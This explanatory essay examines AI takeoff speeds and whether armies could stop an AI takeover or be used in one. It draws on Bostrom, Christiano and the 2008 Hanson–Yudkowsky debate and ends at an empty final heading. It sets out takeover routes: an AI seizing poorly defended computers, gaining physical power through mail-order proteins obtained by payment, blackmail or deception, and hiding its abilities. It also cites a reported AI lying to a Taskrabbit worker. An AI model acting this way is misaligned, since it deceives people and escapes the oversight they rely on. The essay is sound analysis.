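# Takeoff speed and the role of armed forces in AI takeover

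## What do "takeoff" and "takeover" mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, and humans cannot take it back. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers discuss the two together because the length of the takeoff affects how a takeover would go and who could respond. Armed forces seem the obvious candidates, since states already have millions of soldiers, thousands of nuclear weapons and the command systems to direct them. Yet early writers on AI takeover hardly mentioned them, possibly because they expected the takeoff to last days or less, which would leave an army no time to act.

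### Takeover and misalignment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mentions three ways humanity could lose power, and only the third is an AI takeover. First, a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else. Second, AI could spread into so many areas of life that the world becomes too complicated for people to understand or steer. Third, AI systems themselves could seize power.

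Bales then distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. In "domination", AI holds illegitimate power over humans. In "incapacitation", people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a decent daily life. In "disenfranchisement", humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Only disenfranchisement is essential to a takeover as defined above, because even a comfortable, well-fed humanity would have lost control of its future if it had no say in what happens next. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

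The usual explanation for why an AI would seize power is misalignment, which means that the AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. This requires no malice. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an AI that needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The AI lied to a worker on the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit because the lie helped it reach its goal, and the worker solved the puzzle.

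Bales reconstructs the general argument as follows. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal. Money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal, and more is usually better than less, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that an AI's goals leave room for human flourishing. Bales takes the argument seriously but doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

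### The intelligence explosion

The idea of a takeoff goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early, though later writers found the idea frightening.

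The process is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making the next improvement. The term is no longer confined to specialist literature. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) included it among the feared scenarios it explained to general readers.

Whether this loop explodes depends on how hard each improvement is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the point as a fraction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised for a reading group:

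Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

"Optimization power" is the effort going into making the system smarter, and "recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative, since its terms have no agreed units, but it helps show what people disagree about.

If *I* is the system's intelligence, *D* the design effort and *R* the recalcitrance, then $dI/dt = D/R$. While human engineers do the work, *D* stays roughly level, and if *R* does too, *I* grows by about the same amount each month. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself. *D* is then roughly proportional to *I*, and growth becomes exponential if *R* stays level. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy improvements run out, the two effects cancel and growth is steady, even though the machine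 is still improving itself. So Good's loop does not guarantee an explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low around human level, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out a slow one.

An explosion in this sense can also take more than a year. In one of Bostrom's illustrative models, a system takes just under eighteen months to multiply its capacity a thousandfold.

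### Two ways to measure speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days (or up to weeks, elsewhere in the book). The duration affects how people could respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could try things, fail, train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, people would have no time to build new systems but could still use the ones they already have. In a fast one, they could do almost nothing, though Bostrom allows that at the slowest end someone might manage a simple action prepared in advance, comparable to opening the "nuclear suitcase". States already have armies, so on Bostrom's scheme a takeoff lasting a year does not rule out a military response.

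These categories roughly follow common usage, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), but usage varies. The glossary entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, has only two categories, "soft" (years or decades) and "hard" (minutes, days or months). A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but hard by LessWrong's.

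The more serious confusion comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2018 for what Christiano called a slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, by this definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years means about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano's "slow" therefore means that the world goes through a period of growth far faster than today's before it reaches 100% a year, and doesn't specify whether the whole takeoff lasts decades.

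A toy model from the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this concrete. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is just human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Hold human output fixed at 1 and count years from the moment AI matches it:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
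| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 0 to year 1. Over the previous four years, total output grew from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it a full doubling. This scenario therefore just about passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, though someone living through it would see growth rise from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the model would give a fast takeoff.

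Christiano's test is about the shape of the growth curve. AI Impacts generalised it and looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled within four times as many. They found two, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. Output took a thousand years to double in the second case, but this still counts as "faster than slow" because the economy had never before doubled in as little as four thousand.

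A takeoff can therefore be slow by one measure and fast by the other. The economy could grow 19% a year for several years before AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, which would be slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. Or an AI could take years to become superhuman while hiding its abilities, with regulators keeping its products off the market, and economic growth would change very little until the end. Astral Codex Ten reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, raised both possibilities against Christiano.

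"Slow" is also misleading. The forecaster Tom Davidson modelled the kind of takeoff people had been calling slow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI in his model goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. "Gradual takeoff" is a better name for a takeoff spread over years, with increasingly capable AI in wide use along the way. A fast takeoff, which older texts call a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts minutes to days, or weeks at most.

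### One project or the whole economy

Takeoffs can differ in how widely the acceleration is shared as well as in speed. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world. Otherwise, the whole economy accelerates, with many firms and governments moving at a similar pace. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) combines the two distinctions, using "fast" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow" for an acceleration spread across many. This combination is natural, but speed doesn't determine how widely the acceleration is shared.

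Yudkowsky pictures a fast, local takeoff, in which a single AI in a single laboratory improves itself over a few days. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected a gradual, economy-wide takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, which did not happen at any one moment. The mixed cases get less attention. A takeoff could be fast but not local if someone published a cheap new training method and hundreds of companies had superhuman systems by the end of the month. It could be gradual but local if a secret state project pulled a little further ahead of its rivals every year for a decade. Monopolies can last that long. Bostrom points out that China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years.

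Locality matters because a big enough lead could give its holder what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages that would let it achieve complete world domination. By definition, the holder could defeat, bypass or neutralise every army on Earth. It might then create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship, a world democracy or even a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. The holder might also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom's example is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 and may have been in a position to achieve a decisive military advantage, but did not impose a world government.

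Takeoff speed matters for domination mainly because it affects whether a lead is decisive. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the second superpower acquired them very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months after the first. Even a one-month lead would let the leader finish a takeoff lasting a few days before the runner-up began, but a five-year lead might not be decisive in a takeoff lasting decades.

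The link is weaker for takeoffs of intermediate speed, though. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead. The AI reaches the crossover after nine months and strong superintelligence three months later. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader ends up with a decisive strategic advantage even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

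### Armed forces as defence and as instrument

One way existing armed forces could matter to an AI takeover is as a defence. Soldiers could seize a data centre, missiles could destroy it, and the threat of either might deter whoever was running it. For this to work, somebody in authority has to notice the danger, know what to hit and give the order before the AI has made the order useless.

Armed forces could also be an instrument that an AI uses to take or keep power. The AI might break into command systems or deceive the people who run them. Or it might already be handling sensing, planning, logistics and firing because states had handed these over for ordinary military reasons. Bales includes AI embedded in military systems among the things that could put AI in a position to seize further power. People could use such forces in a coup too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes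 leaders who replace their human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters to stage a coup. That would be a human seizure of power, not an AI takeover, though it could involve the same army.

Early writers on AI takeover mostly expected that armed forces would neither resist the AI nor be used by it, because they pictured a machine that would surpass the rest of the world before any army acted and would have better tools than an army's. Writers who expect a gradual takeoff came to expect both, since years of warning would give states time to use their weapons against AI and also time to hand control of those weapons to it.

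## How did Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff leave armies no time to act?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. After that, he thought, it might need only another week to gain physical power of its own, without using anyone's factories or weapons. If both estimates are right, existing armed forces would play almost no role. The estimates depend on fairly specific claims about feedback, computers and chemistry.

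### From faster computers to self-improving AI

The first version of the argument, in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, was about the speed of computers. Computing power was doubling about every eighteen months with humans doing the research, and he asked what would happen once computers did it.

Suppose each doubling of computing power takes eighteen months of the researchers' own working time, and the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so on paper computing power becomes infinite after three years, though physics would stop this at some point. All the doublings after the tenth would take about a day in total.

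In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of a debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky called this "horrifyingly naive". He kept the underlying idea that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not". He predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. He thought the resulting AI could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can make more of themselves.

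Yudkowsky thought human progress had nothing like the loop of recursive self-improvement. Human brains worked out the methods of science, and science produced the knowledge that engineers use to build bridges, but a better bridge doesn't improve the engineer's brain. An AI that finds a better way to store and retrieve memories can put it straight into its own code.

People often told Yudkowsky that humanity already improves itself in this way, through farming or science. He answered that inventing science does not rewire anyone's neurons. Hanson replied in a comment on the post that new channels of growth had opened further channels before, and that the question was how similar those cases were to this one.

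### Why feedback should fizzle out or explode

Yudkowsky explained the effect of a loop with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total interest received grows in a straight line:

y = m·t

Here *t* is time and *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth depends on how much has already built up:

dy/dt = m·y

In this second equation, *m* is the interest rate, and the solution is exponential. A $100 bond paying 10% a year yields $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it.

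Yudkowsky did not think that equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI. An AI would have many such loops feeding into one another, along with sudden insights and dead ends, and each round would magnify the unevenness of the last. He therefore expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode. His examples of stalling were a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), which optimises itself once, gets perhaps 50% faster and never improves again, and EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb and made some progress before it stopped improving. A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

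Yudkowsky based his expectation of an intelligence explosion on evolution. Natural selection is a blind search that applies roughly constant pressure, yet it went from early brains to human ones without visibly slowing. The human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. So there seems to be no barrier below human level, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect one exactly at human level.

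This is decent evidence that AI can reach human level without hitting a wall. It's much weaker evidence about how steep the curve is afterwards, and the keyhole looks wider than he suggested. Take a slightly more general equation, dy/dt = m·yᵖ, where *p* measures how strongly existing ability feeds into further growth. Let ability start at 1 and let *m* be 1 per year:

| p | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 10 years |
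|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 11 |
| ½ | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 (interest reinvested) | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | infinite | |

Every value of *p* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes, so gradual growth does not require a precise value of *p*. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that real progress comes in jumps that no smooth curve captures. But he also concluded from those jumps that nobody could predict a takeoff's course mathematically. If so, it is hard to be confident that gradual paths are rare.

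Yudkowsky later treated the matter as more open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked each side to write down the returns it assumed on reinvested thinking, so that historical evidence could count against those assumptions. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover an explosion, a fizzle and a middle case in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress.

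### Why a runaway process could take hours

Runaway growth can still be slow, so Yudkowsky needed a further argument for a takeoff lasting only hours or weeks. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he based that argument on the first nuclear reactor.

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court. Each fission releases neutrons that can set off further fissions, and *k* is the average number it sets off. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942, and the next afternoon Fermi had the last control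 rod pulled out in small steps until the pile went critical. He let it run for 28 minutes with *k* at only 1.0006. The intensity doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in total.

Yudkowsky noted that Fermi's nuclear pile took years to build but ran at the speed of neutrons once it worked, so he thought slow progress in AI research was a poor guide to how fast a finished AI would improve. He also thought a small change could have a very large effect. If each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 others on average, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process stops, but at 1.0006 the process can continue indefinitely. The physicists passed the threshold of one by adding material at the same steady pace as before, so a government watching from outside would have seen nothing unusual that day. Yudkowsky concluded that people could not count on warning of AI far in advance.

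Yudkowsky's comparison is also weak because the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each generation takes as well as on *k*. At his figure of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. A generation in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second because a few neutrons emerge late, so the reaction doubled in two minutes. Without those late neutrons, it would have doubled in about a tenth of a second. If each generation took a month, the same *k* would give a doubling time of 96 years.

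Yudkowsky pictured an AI editing its own code as it ran, so that each round of self-improvement would finish quickly. If each round instead requires designing a new model, running experiments and training for months, people have time to notice what is happening, even with strong feedback between rounds. Much of the later disagreement about takeoff speed is about how long each round takes.

Fermi had also predicted the critical layer and had cadmium rods ready to shut the reaction down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants this but attributes the experiment's safety to the low power and the absence of surprises. If some unknown effect had pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than a person could react, the rods would have gone in too late.

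### A sudden gain in computing power

*Recursive Self-Improvement* dealt with the loop in which an AI improves itself. *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, added an event that could set off that loop. Yudkowsky's example is an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. To an observer, it looks stuck.

The AI then studies the software that runs other people's machines and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought it could do this without genius, as long as it could read a great deal of machine code. Renting computers legally might also work.

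If the AI now has ten thousand times as much computing power but uses it so badly that it improves itself only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so each is more likely to lead to another. In the reactor comparison, the AI has added more uranium, and *k* may now be above 1. Yudkowsky compared this with human evolution, in which brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

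Yudkowsky listed other ways an AI's abilities could jump suddenly. Processors perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so an AI that learned to use processors well could suddenly think much faster. The biggest jump would come when the AI could do AI research as well as the people who built it. He declined to put numbers on any of this and made only "qualitative predictions".

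Once the AI seizes other computers, armed forces may no longer have a single target to strike, though the post leaves this implicit. Before the seizure, the AI runs on one cluster in one building. Afterwards it may be on machines in offices and homes all over the world, many of them in the country considering the strike. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which are controlled by monitoring plutonium and enriched uranium. Computers, he argued, were already everywhere, and people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. This part is now dated, because companies train the most capable models in enormous, conspicuous data centres. But an AI might not need a building that size once it had been trained.

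### How a program gets physical power

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky answers an objection that a general could still raise. The objection is that a program without a body is no great threat, because it can act only as fast as people carry out its orders or machines move.

Yudkowsky started with the speed of thought. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and signals travel along nerves at no more than 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A brain that runs a million times faster than ours would therefore be physically possible. It would live through a year of thinking every 31 seconds and about 19,500 years in a week. Yudkowsky compared such a mind to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into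 finding the shortest route to faster arms.

Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology would be a good way for an AI to act on the physical world faster. The engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that could perform more than a million operations a second. Because atoms are ready-made, precise parts, the machines could also copy themselves exponentially.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can work out which molecules will do a particular job. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order, then gets at least one person to receive and combine the products, through payment, blackmail or deception. This gives it a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take "on the order of a week" from when the AI first becomes able to do the design work. Most of that week is waiting, since some laboratories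 at the time advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. He presented this as one path he had thought of with an ordinary brain, and assumed that a superintelligence would find a better one.

An AI with such machines no longer depends on human industry. An army needs fuel, spare parts, ammunition and many people, and an opponent can cut off any of these, but machines that copy themselves from common atoms have no such supply line. The AI would also have little reason to capture weapons, since it could make better tools. Yudkowsky wrote that it "need not bother with marching robot armies", or with blackmail or subtle economic pressure.

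In the chapter, Yudkowsky discusses war between humans and AIs as part of a picture he thought misleading. People tend to imagine a hostile AI as something like a human genius. With many such AIs, the result might be like a conflict between nations, which either side could win. Yudkowsky saw no reason why AI should advance from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at genius. He noted that a contest between David and Goliath makes a good story, unlike one between Goliath and a fruit fly.

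Yudkowsky also wrote that the people designing a safe AI must not assume that they can monitor or rewrite it against its will, or threaten it with superior military force. This is partly a forecast and partly an engineering rule. He gave three reasons for assuming very large jumps in intelligence: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and he thought such jumps probable. The first two would hold even if the jumps were unlikely, just as an engineer designs a bridge for loads it may never carry.

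The week is the least convincing number in the argument, because it assumes that the chemistry works more or less the first time. Nineteen thousand years of thinking can get a great deal out of existing data, but it can't replace measurements that nobody has made, and every failed attempt would require another delivery. If the AI needed fifty rounds at 72 hours each, the week would become 150 days. AI programs have since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but no self-copying molecular machinery has followed. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because those programs are nothing like the mind he described, but it does suggest that design was not the only hard step.

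### Takeoff length against military response times

Armed forces work at very different speeds depending on what they have to do, and past cases give a rough idea of each.

- **Launching missiles.** American land-based missiles can leave their silos within about five minutes of a president's order. They take roughly half an hour to reach another continent.
- **Raising the alert.** On the night of 24 October 1973 a Soviet letter hinted at sending troops to the Middle East. Washington put its forces on a higher alert worldwide within a few hours.
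- **Mobilising.** Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the first American units reached Saudi Arabia within a week. The American-led coalition did not start its air campaign until 17 January 1991, five and a half months after the invasion.
- **Fielding a new weapon.** The Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the summer of 1945. Peacetime programmes take longer. The main development contract for the F-35 fighter dates from 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015.

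Suppose that the clock starts when the takeoff does and that a response must be complete before the takeoff ends:

| Takeoff | Launch missiles | Raise alert | Mobilise | Field a new weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Only if the order comes in the first 25 minutes | No | No | No |
| One week | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a few units | No |
| Six months | Yes | Yes | Only if it starts within two weeks | No |
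| Five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a crash programme begun within two years |

Stopping a one-hour takeoff looks hopeless even with missiles. Somebody would have 25 minutes to notice that a program was no longer behaving normally, convince a head of government, and work out what to hit.

Even if the AI became superintelligent in an hour, on Yudkowsky's account it would then wait about a week for its molecular machinery. During that week, missiles would be ready and the AI would still depend on ordinary computers and couriers. Armed forces would have time to raise the alert and launch, so speed alone doesn't explain why they would fail to act. The argument also depends on the AI hiding its plans, or spreading over so many machines that there is no sensible target. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect both, but they concern the AI's cunning more than its speed.

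A six-month takeoff is outside the range Yudkowsky predicted, and it could give armies time to act. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, everyone knew within hours, and a coalition still took most of six months to get ready. Governments facing an AI would first have to agree that something was wrong. If that took more than two weeks, they would have only the forces already in place, though those could still do a lot of damage to a data centre.

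A 2008 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor called the chapter's claims about the speed of a takeover implausible but said they mattered little, because the argument needs only that the first AI gain an important advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. Speed does matter little for the chapter's main purpose, which was to persuade people that the first powerful AI must be safe. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, the first AI absorbs the internet's computing power and then holds back its rivals by economic domination or covert action, which could take a long time. But a lead over other AI projects does not guarantee a lead over armies, and for armies the difference between a week and six months is large.

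A five-year takeoff would leave time for almost every response, including some new weapons. Yudkowsky wrote that if no sharp jumps came, it should be possible to switch to making sure that most AIs were friendly. Laws might then help by requiring researchers to report their safety plans or by penalising those whose AIs did damage. But he expected political campaigns of that kind to need decades, which is longer than even a five-year takeoff would allow.

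## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky say about arsenals, factories and war in 2008?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, mostly about whether a self-improving AI could outgrow the rest of the world. They also argued about missiles, factories and war, often in the comments, where Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist James Miller joined in. Yudkowsky thought existing arsenals would matter in some technological races, though not in a race to build AI.

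### Missiles against crude nanotechnology

In *Total Nano Domination*, posted on 27 November 2008, Yudkowsky considered whether one country could develop molecular nanotechnology first and use it to take over the world. With computers, many countries had advanced together, and no country's lead had given it the kind of military advantage that the United States briefly had with the atomic bomb.

Nanotechnology looked more dangerous because a molecular factory could make most of its own inputs, including solar cells to power itself, so its owner could grow without trading with anyone. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead seems like enough.

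Yudkowsky then argued that a week might be far too short unless somebody had already published tested weapon designs. The owner of a self-copying machine would still need fusion weapons, bacteria that spy on people, or some other means of control, and all of these take a great deal of design work.

Self-copying also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. If 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results, several others will be close behind the first to reach 100%. Those countries would also still have their old weapons, and Yudkowsky wrote that intercontinental missiles with thermonuclear warheads "have deterrent effects against crude nanotechnology". On this path nobody gains a sudden military advantage and the world is safe, although he put a question mark after "safe".

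His main reason for taking this gradual path seriously was that design is hard even when manufacturing is easy. He thought Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* made cautious assumptions everywhere except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a faulty component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Software engineers control every bit in a computer and still need enormous effort to get the behavior they want.

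In this story, the arsenals only have to restrain the leader until the others, who are nearly there, catch up. But Yudkowsky was not confident that even this would work. He couldn't say what would happen to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return, if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-copying machines within a year. Presumably the worry is that a state expecting its missiles to stop working next year has a reason to use them before then.

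### What a one-day lead could buy

Yudkowsky next supposed that the world had come through all this safely, that nanotechnology had spread across many countries, and that there was a race to build brain emulations. A brain emulation, or "em", is a hypothetical working copy of a human brain run as software. Hanson thought ems were a more likely route to machine intelligence than hand-written AI, so this example was closer to the future he expected.

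In this scenario, one state develops research-capable ems a day before anyone else, while other teams' ems still have seizures and memory faults. Because nanotechnology has already produced extremely fast computers, the working ems might run at 10,000 times human speed. The table converts clock time into thinking time for one em. Half an hour is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

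| Em's speed compared with a human | Half an hour | 50 minutes | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 18 seconds | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 7 months | almost a year | 27 years |
| A million times | 57 years | 95 years | 2,700 years |

At a steady 10,000 times human speed, the one-day lead gives the first team's ems about 27 years of research. But Yudkowsky expected the ems to speed themselves up. In his example, they spend the first hour, about a year to them, reaching 100,000 times human speed. They spend the second hour, over ten years to them, reaching a million times human speed. If they stayed at that speed for the remaining 22 hours, they would have had about 2,500 years to think before the second team's ems could do any research.

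Yudkowsky also gave a case with a smaller lead. Everyone has ems running at 10,000 times human speed, and one state finds a change that makes its ems think 50% faster, 50 minutes before its rivals find it. In those 50 minutes the rivals' ems live through about a year and the leader's through about a year and a half. He supposed that the leader uses the extra half-year to find a couple more 50% improvements. Together the three improvements multiply speed by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so when the rivals find the first one, the leader's ems are already running more than three times as fast as theirs.

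All of this depends on which technology arrives first. If ems came before fast computers, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed, and Yudkowsky agreed that a one-day lead would then bring no special advantage. He also didn't believe in the scenario as a forecast, because he expected somebody with computers that powerful to build a misaligned AI by brute force, and the world to end soon afterwards.

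The arithmetic is correct, but it only covers how much the ems could think. The rival states would still have their missiles, and the post doesn't explain how the leading ems would stop them. By the time a missile launched early on the first day landed, the ems would have had some months to think but only half an hour to build anything. Yudkowsky could reply that nanofactories already exist in this world and can build quickly, or that nobody would launch, because a rival whose ems had stopped having seizures a day early would look much the same from outside. These are good reasons to think deterrence would be fragile, but they don't establish that one day would be enough to end it.

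### Technologies that contain their own supply chain

Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as a technology takes in more of its own supply chain. He guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950 and the Soviet Union got hold of it, the Soviets could not use it to take over the world, because computing depends on chip factories that the machine can't replace. But the owner of a nanofactory with a library of designs for generators and surveillance bacteria might succeed, because the nanofactory could build more nanofactories.

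His other example was a news story in which a laboratory announces a battery that is 50% better. Usually nothing comes of such stories, because the battery is too hard or too expensive to manufacture. If any design could be built at once, a defence minister who read the story might have five minutes before every weapon on the other side contained the new battery, so a laboratory result could set off an international crisis.

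Some simple mathematics supports him. Suppose two sides grow at the same rate and one of them started earlier. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A one-week lead makes the leader 128 times larger if capacity doubles every day, but only about 1.3% larger if it doubles every year, which is too little to notice. Armies have always relied on growth being slow enough that they have time to photograph the other side's new factory, argue about what it is for, and build something in reply.

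The formula assumes that the leader can double its capacity without outside help. If every doubling needs parts from fifty other countries, the leader grows only as fast as its suppliers can deliver, and they can refuse to supply it. Hanson's reply focused on this assumption.

### Could an AI build what it needs without anyone noticing?

Hanson answered the same day with *Dreams of Autarky*, made up mostly of extracts from an essay he had written in 1999. He thought futurists tended to imagine groups that need nobody else. One example was self-sufficient colonies in space, though hardly anybody wants to build one in Antarctica or under the sea, where it would be easier. Another was Drexler's factories working alone, though such a factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which would take far better AI than existed. Hanson put a small group that takes over the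 world through its own inventions in the same category. He suspected that people imagine these things because our ancestors lived in small tribes that did provide for themselves.

That may explain the idea's appeal, but it isn't evidence against it. Hanson gave a better argument on 2 December in *Whither Manufacturing?*, where he denied that production generally tends to become more local. Large plants often produce more cheaply. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output rises with its volume, while the cost of its machinery rises more like its surface area. A plant with a thousand times the output needs machinery costing only about a hundred times as much, or a tenth as much per unit. Transport costs and the need for variety favour smaller plants, and the best size depends on the balance. Hanson added that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, and that they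 employ skilled people because they don't know how to automate the work.

Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He too expected automation to increase gradually, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until, in some cases, no operators were left. But he thought the incentive to automate would be tremendous, as it is inside a computer chip, where nobody could afford to pay a person to watch each transistor. He also pointed out that a typical computer does its heavy computing on its own processors, even though sending the task to a specialised machine elsewhere would be cheap. Hanson replied that automation and independence are separate matters, since each firm might automate one stage of production and ship parts to the others.

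Hanson then wrote that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for Yudkowsky's AI to build its equipment undetected. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with somewhat better than human social skills could invent a cover story or pay a bribe for nearly anything. Laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers, and he saw no reason why an AI's order should raise an alarm.

Hanson doubted that "a few mail-order proteins" would be enough. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson replied that he was only drawing attention to how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a tiny industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world". Yudkowsky's next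 comment was about how much computing power a human-level mind needs, and the exchange ended there.

I find Hanson more convincing on ordinary production. An AI that buys from many suppliers has many chances to be noticed, and soldiers or police could seize its warehouses and power lines. This makes a secret build-up slower and riskier. It is still possible, because the AI needn't tell each supplier what the parts are for.

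The mail-order route tries to avoid all this by making the first order very small. Ribosomes do copy themselves, but only inside a living cell that supplies the ingredients. Many steps lie between a protein and an industry that could defeat an army, and each needs debugging, which Yudkowsky had described five days earlier as the main reason to expect nanotechnology to arrive gradually. He would say that a superintelligence debugs far better than people do. That may be true, but then the argument depends entirely on how intelligent the AI is, which was Hanson's point.

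### What a government would do with a lead

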